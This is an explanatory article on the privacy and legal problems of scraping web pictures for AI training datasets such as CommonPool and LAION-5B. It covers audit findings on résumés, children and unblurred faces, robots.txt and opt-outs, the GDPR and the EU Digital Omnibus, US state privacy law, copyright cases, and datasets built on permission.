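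In a separate search for résumés, software found 3,634 pictures containing words such as "resume" or "cover letter", of which 805 showed a legible document that was not obviously fake. The researchers matched 168 of these to a real person's LinkedIn profile or other online presence, using at least three details such as job title and graduation year. Some of the résumés disclosed a home address, a disability, a government identification number or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

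The table separates what the researchers confirmed from what they estimated for the whole dataset.

| | Confirmed | Sample | Estimate for all of CommonPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés of people with an online presence | 168 | 12.8 million pairs | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Pictures of real faces in which the blurring tool found no face | 854 | 100,000 pairs | 100 to 119 million |
| Pairs from websites in US children's privacy schemes | 315 | 12.8 million pairs | 272,000 to 358,000 |

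CommonPool's download program blurs every face that its makers' detector found, unless the user switches the blurring off. Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's detector on 100,000 random pictures, and in 1,445 of them it found a face where the original detector had found none. They checked these by eye and found that 854 showed real people, 357 were drawings and 234 were mistakes. The true number of unblurred faces must be higher, because this method leaves out faces that both detectors missed and pictures in which the original detector found only some of the faces. However, most of the missed faces covered less than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20, which makes them hard to recognise. The picture or caption included a name in 52 cases, and 48 pictures clearly showed a child under 13.

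Blurring a face also leaves the rest of the file unchanged. A caption may still name the person, and many cameras save the time and location in the file. About 102,000 of the sampled pictures had location tags, and 28.6% of those the researchers checked gave exact coordinates. If the rest of the dataset is similar, around 29 million pictures in CommonPool give exact coordinates. These would reveal only a harbour in the case of the blogger's picture of fishing boats, but for a picture of a baby in a cot they could reveal the family's address.

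In 2024, Human Rights Watch searched LAION-5B for photographs of children and found 170 of children from Brazil and 190 of children from Australia. Each review covered less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 pictures. One caption gave the full names of two boys, their ages (three and four), and the name of their preschool in Perth. The reviewers did not take a random sample, so these counts cannot be used to estimate how many such pictures the dataset contained.

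### Is a public picture free to use?

Spelled out, the defence of scraping runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone could see the picture without a password.
2. Whoever put it online accepted that strangers might copy it.
3. Training a model on it does the people concerned no more harm than looking at it.
4. So a developer needs nobody's permission.

It can be hard to establish whether a picture was open to anyone. One website that supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool, or some 50 million pairs, now shows visitors a login page. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether it did so when the dataset's makers collected the links. Human Rights Watch found stills from YouTube videos that their uploaders had marked "unlisted". Anyone with the address can open such a video, but people choose that setting to keep strangers away.

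The claim about acceptance assumes that the person in the picture put it online, or at least agreed to it. Someone who found their own leaked medical records through LAION-5B had done neither. When they asked for the pictures to be taken down, a LAION member replied that the hosting website was responsible, because LAION's curators "are not hosting any of these images". That was true, but users could still find the pictures through LAION's table. When someone posts an intimate picture of a former partner in revenge, only the person who posted it has accepted that it may be copied.

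A child's picture posted by a parent is a harder case. Parents make most decisions for small children, including whether to put a birthday photograph on a public blog. But a mother who posted one for the grandparents in 2012 can't have had image generators in mind, and the child may object at 18 to a choice that nobody can reverse.

A dataset of people's pictures can do harm even if the model trained on it does not, because the dataset gathers scattered pictures in one place and keeps their captions after the pictures are gone. This can reduce what legal scholars call "practical obscurity", the protection people get from being hard to find. Developers can fairly point out that a model trained on a billion pictures usually retains nothing recognisable from any one of them. Search engines have also copied public pictures for decades, and few people mind.

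Hong and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. Showing a jobseeker's résumé to employers through a search engine fits that setting, but passing it to people building image generators as part of a dataset does not, even though the résumé is equally public in both cases.

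The defence works for the picture of fishing boats if no one in it is recognisable, because then only the photographer's interests are at stake, but it fails for the medical and intimate pictures. The software that collects pictures cannot determine who posted them or why, so it would not be enough to reply that such pictures are rare and that developers should leave them out.

Skipping risky websites would still leave many sensitive pictures in the data. Hong and colleagues found 14 pictures with a child's face among the 315 pairs from sites in children's privacy schemes, which suggests about 14,000 from such sites in all of CommonPool. Their random sample of 100,000 contained 48 children, which corresponds to about 6 million in the full dataset, counting only those whose faces the blurring tool missed. The schemes don't cover every site for children, but most pictures of children evidently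 come from elsewhere. The researchers also searched captions for words such as "child" and found passports, birth certificates and hospital pictures, often from news sites and blogs.

### Opt-outs and robots.txt

Hugging Face, the site that hosts CommonPool's table, offers a tool from the company Spawning that lets people search for their pictures and have them removed. The tool helps only people who already know about the dataset, and it doesn't remove pictures from copies that others have downloaded.

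Website operators have an older method, a text file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. An operator can keep Common Crawl out by adding the lines "User-agent: CCBot" and "Disallow: /". Common Crawl follows such instructions. Hong and colleagues say the instructions are not legally enforceable, and note that people have accused some AI companies of running crawlers that ignore them.

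Websites' instructions to AI crawlers mostly came too late for the big image datasets. CommonPool's links come from snapshots that Common Crawl took between 2014 and 2022, but many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023, and a new robots.txt file does not remove anything from an old snapshot. The program that downloads CommonPool's pictures doesn't check robots.txt either. It does skip any picture to which the site's operator has attached a refusal, but the operator has to attach one to each picture.

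By April 2025, 21.4% of the sampled links had failed. In 19% of those cases, or about 4% of all sampled links, the server refused access. Hong and colleagues call this an explicit rejection of consent. A refusal shows that the site's operator blocks automated downloads, perhaps only to save money on traffic. It doesn't show what the people in the pictures want.

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 websites used in three large text datasets to measure how fast sites were restricting crawlers. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt restrictions came to cover about 5% of the text in C4, Google's collection of web pages, and over 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. These figures describe text, so the share for pictures could be higher or lower. They suggest that a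 developer who respects such restrictions today loses a much larger share of the best sources than of the web as a whole.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators, suggests in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that developers exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping. According to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, signs of opposition include robots.txt files and the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. Public comments on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

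Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* questions how far a robots.txt file represents a person's wishes, and warns of accidental monopolies. Zyte sells scraping services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. The operator of a photo-sharing site may block crawlers to sell the pictures to an AI company itself. The same point counts against scrapers, since an operator who allows every crawler has not asked the people in the pictures either.

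### What European law allows now

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is public. Whoever collects it needs one of six legal grounds. Scrapers do not have people's consent, so private companies usually rely on another ground, "legitimate interest". *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which the European Data Protection Board adopted in final form on 10 November 2026, lists three conditions for using this ground. Companies should assess all three before they start.

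The company must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. Building a particular image generator would probably qualify, but collecting billions of pictures in case they prove useful might not.

The company must also need the personal data, meaning that no less intrusive method would reasonably work as well. This is hard to show for faces. When Gadre and colleagues trained CLIP models on versions of CommonPool with and without blurred faces, the models did about equally well on their tests. A company training that kind of model would therefore struggle to explain why it needs the faces. A company whose model has to draw people has a better case, but it would still have to explain why it needs the 136,000 résumés.

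Finally, the interests of the people in the data must not outweigh the company's, given what those people could reasonably expect. Hong and colleagues think this balance may go against developers, because most of the résumés with a known date went online before 2022, when hardly anyone expected a model to train on them. The balance also depends on what the company does to limit the harm, and the law's wording gives particular weight to children's interests.

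Regulators have already rejected the argument in an extreme case. Italy fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 for scraping images of faces, according to an overview by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But Clearview built its collection to let clients identify strangers. An image generator that draws imaginary people poses a less direct threat, so the decision doesn't show how a regulator would treat it.

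A company relying on legitimate interest needs a further exception to use the special categories of data in Article 9, such as data about health or sex life. Two such exceptions are that the person gave explicit consent or "manifestly" made the information public themselves, but neither covers the leaked medical picture or the intimate one. Another exception covers research, but it requires safeguards, and a company training a commercial product would probably not qualify.

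Hong and colleagues read Article 9 of the GDPR broadly, to include any photograph that reveals someone's race. On that reading, nearly every holiday snapshot with a face in it would need an exception. The GDPR's preamble is narrower about biometric data, counting a photograph of a face only when someone processes it by technical means that can identify a particular person.

A scraper must normally also tell people that it has their data. Under the EDPB's draft on scraping, it would not have to tell each person individually if doing so were impossible or took disproportionate effort, as it would for billions of pictures. LAION, for instance, has a public notice on its website with an email address for removal requests.

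### The EU's plan to change the rules for AI training

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, a new Article 88c would have confirmed legitimate interest as a ground for developing and running AI, and an addition to Article 9 would have created an exception for special categories of data.

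The member states changed their position on Article 88c within weeks. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they opposed it in a draft of 15 April 2026. By 21 May a new draft suggested that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported. The Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

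*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the new version, now called Article 88 bis. Companies could use personal data to develop and run AI without consent, on the ground of legitimate interest. They would have to weigh people's interests against their own, and people could still object. Special categories of data could be present only as a residue that nobody set out to collect. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

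Under present law, a company that scrapes the leaked medical picture has no exception to rely on, whether or not it knows about the picture. Under the Council's text, the company could lawfully hold the picture until it discovered the picture, so much would depend on how hard companies have to look. The fallback would also be difficult for a company that publishes its model's weights, since it cannot control what the model produces on other people's computers.

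In *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies*, the privacy group noyb argues that the text would make nearly any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", and that the Council's references to safeguards add nothing because those duties apply anyway. The references do repeat existing law, but the decision to keep legitimate interest as the ground fits better with Cornelißen's reading, in which the balancing test survives. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also reports that the ground stays in Article 6, with a right to object. If the test survives, the main effect would be to end the argument over whether AI training can be a legitimate interest, though companies could still lose on necessity or balance.

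The Council rejected another Commission proposal, a narrower definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council would instead relax the rules for data in which codes replace people's names, when the recipient cannot work out who they are. This would do little to ease the rules for photographs, because a face identifies a person without a name.

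None of this is law yet. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The Council and Parliament can negotiate only after that.

### Public information in American state law

Unlike the GDPR, American privacy laws exempt much public information. California's law exempts information that a business has a "reasonable basis to believe" the person lawfully made public, or that comes from widely distributed media. It also exempts information that the person shared with someone who then passed it on, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience.

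Hong and colleagues argue that anyone who scrapes indiscriminately cannot have a reasonable basis for believing anything about a particular picture, since they never consider pictures individually. That would bring most of CommonPool under the law. A company could answer that the exemption for widely distributed media applies regardless of what the person in the picture wanted, so it would cover the picture of the student at the queer event. The leaked medical picture falls outside the exemption on either view, because nobody made it public lawfully. The intimate picture presumably does too, because its subject shared it with one person.

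Oregon's law is stricter in one respect, because it requires consent before a company uses sensitive data, including any data about a known child under 13. Hong and colleagues conclude that a company cannot avoid this requirement by taking a child's details from a public website. That conclusion may go too far, because they also explain that Oregon's law does not count public information as "personal data". The outcome for the birthday photograph could depend on whether the mother's decision to post it counts as the child's.

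Both laws apply only to organisations above a certain size. California's covers businesses that, for example, have more than $25 million in annual revenue, but not non-profits. Oregon's covers organisations that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents, including many non-profits since July 2025. California's law may therefore not apply to a university group that compiles a dataset, even though it applies to a large company that trains on it.

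American law on computer hacking offers little protection to people whose pictures are collected from public websites. In 2022 a federal appeals court held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that the ban on accessing a computer "without authorization" does not apply to public websites. hiQ, the company scraping LinkedIn, still lost because a court ruled separately that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The parties then settled.

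### Copyright

Copyright protects the person who takes a photograph, not the person in it. In Germany, Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his photographs while it was building a dataset. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024, relying on an exception for scientific research, and a higher court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. The photograph was on a picture agency's website that banned automated copying, but the appeal judges held that the ban, written in ordinary prose, was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. They allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The case concerned only the making of the dataset, so the courts did not decide whether a company may train a commercial model on it.

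Getty Images' case against Stability AI in London did not settle whether pictures may be collected without consent. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the main remaining copyright claim because Stable Diffusion's weights do not store copies of Getty's pictures. It found some trademark infringement because early versions had produced Getty's watermark. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal the copyright ruling.

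### What permitted pictures can replace

If models trained on permitted pictures are good enough, the case for scraping without consent becomes much weaker, including under the GDPR's condition that the data be necessary. The best-known test is CommonCanvas (2023), an image generator. It was trained on CommonCatalog, which contains about 70 million Flickr photos under Creative Commons licences. Human judges rated its largest version about as good as Stable Diffusion 2, whose makers had drawn on billions of LAION's links.

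CommonCanvas's 70 million pictures are a tiny number compared with LAION-5B, but closer to the size of the sets that developers now keep after filtering. MONET has 104 million pairs, and NVIDIA's model was trained on 137 million. Those developers could choose from billions, however, while CommonCanvas had to take most of what was available. Its pictures were uploaded between 2004 and 2014, so the model was trained on nothing more recent. Image generators have also improved a great deal since Stable Diffusion 2.

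CommonCanvas also relied indirectly on scraped data. Most of the Flickr pictures had no useful captions, so a model called BLIP-2 wrote them. BLIP-2 was trained partly on 115 million pictures from LAION-400M. Someone who objects to any benefit from scraping would have to object to CommonCanvas too, although its new dataset does keep out strangers' résumés.

For models that recognise pictures, the number of training pictures seems to matter more than their source. Radford and colleagues trained one version of CLIP on 15 million captioned Flickr pictures and another on 15 million of their own web pairs, and the two did about equally well on average. Both did far worse than CLIP trained on all 400 million web pairs. The permitted Flickr pictures were therefore about as useful, one for one, as the scraped pictures, but there were too few of them.

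Other collections are smaller still. Spawning's PD12M has about 12 million pictures that are in the public domain or whose owners have given up their rights. Companies with their own picture libraries can use more. Freepik, for example, helped train F-Lite on about 80 million licensed pictures. F-Lite could still produce nudity and sexualised people, so permission does not make a model safe or fair.

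A photographer's licence does not show whether the people in the picture agreed to its use. In 2019 IBM published a dataset of about a million Creative Commons photographs from Flickr, meant to make face recognition fairer, and some people were dismayed to find themselves in it. Asking everyone for consent is possible on a small scale. Sony AI's FHIBE (2025) contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom gave informed consent and can withdraw it. It is useful for testing models for bias, but far too small for pre-training.

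A developer who cannot ask people for consent could leave out pictures of them. CommonPool's detector found a face in about a quarter of the pictures in Hong and colleagues' random sample, so dropping such pictures would keep about three-quarters of the dataset. Roughly one in 90 of the remaining pictures would still contain a face that the detector missed, and pictures of passports and bank cards that show no face would also remain. The resulting model would be poor at drawing people or describing them to a blind user, but this would hardly matter for a model that identifies plants or reads road signs.
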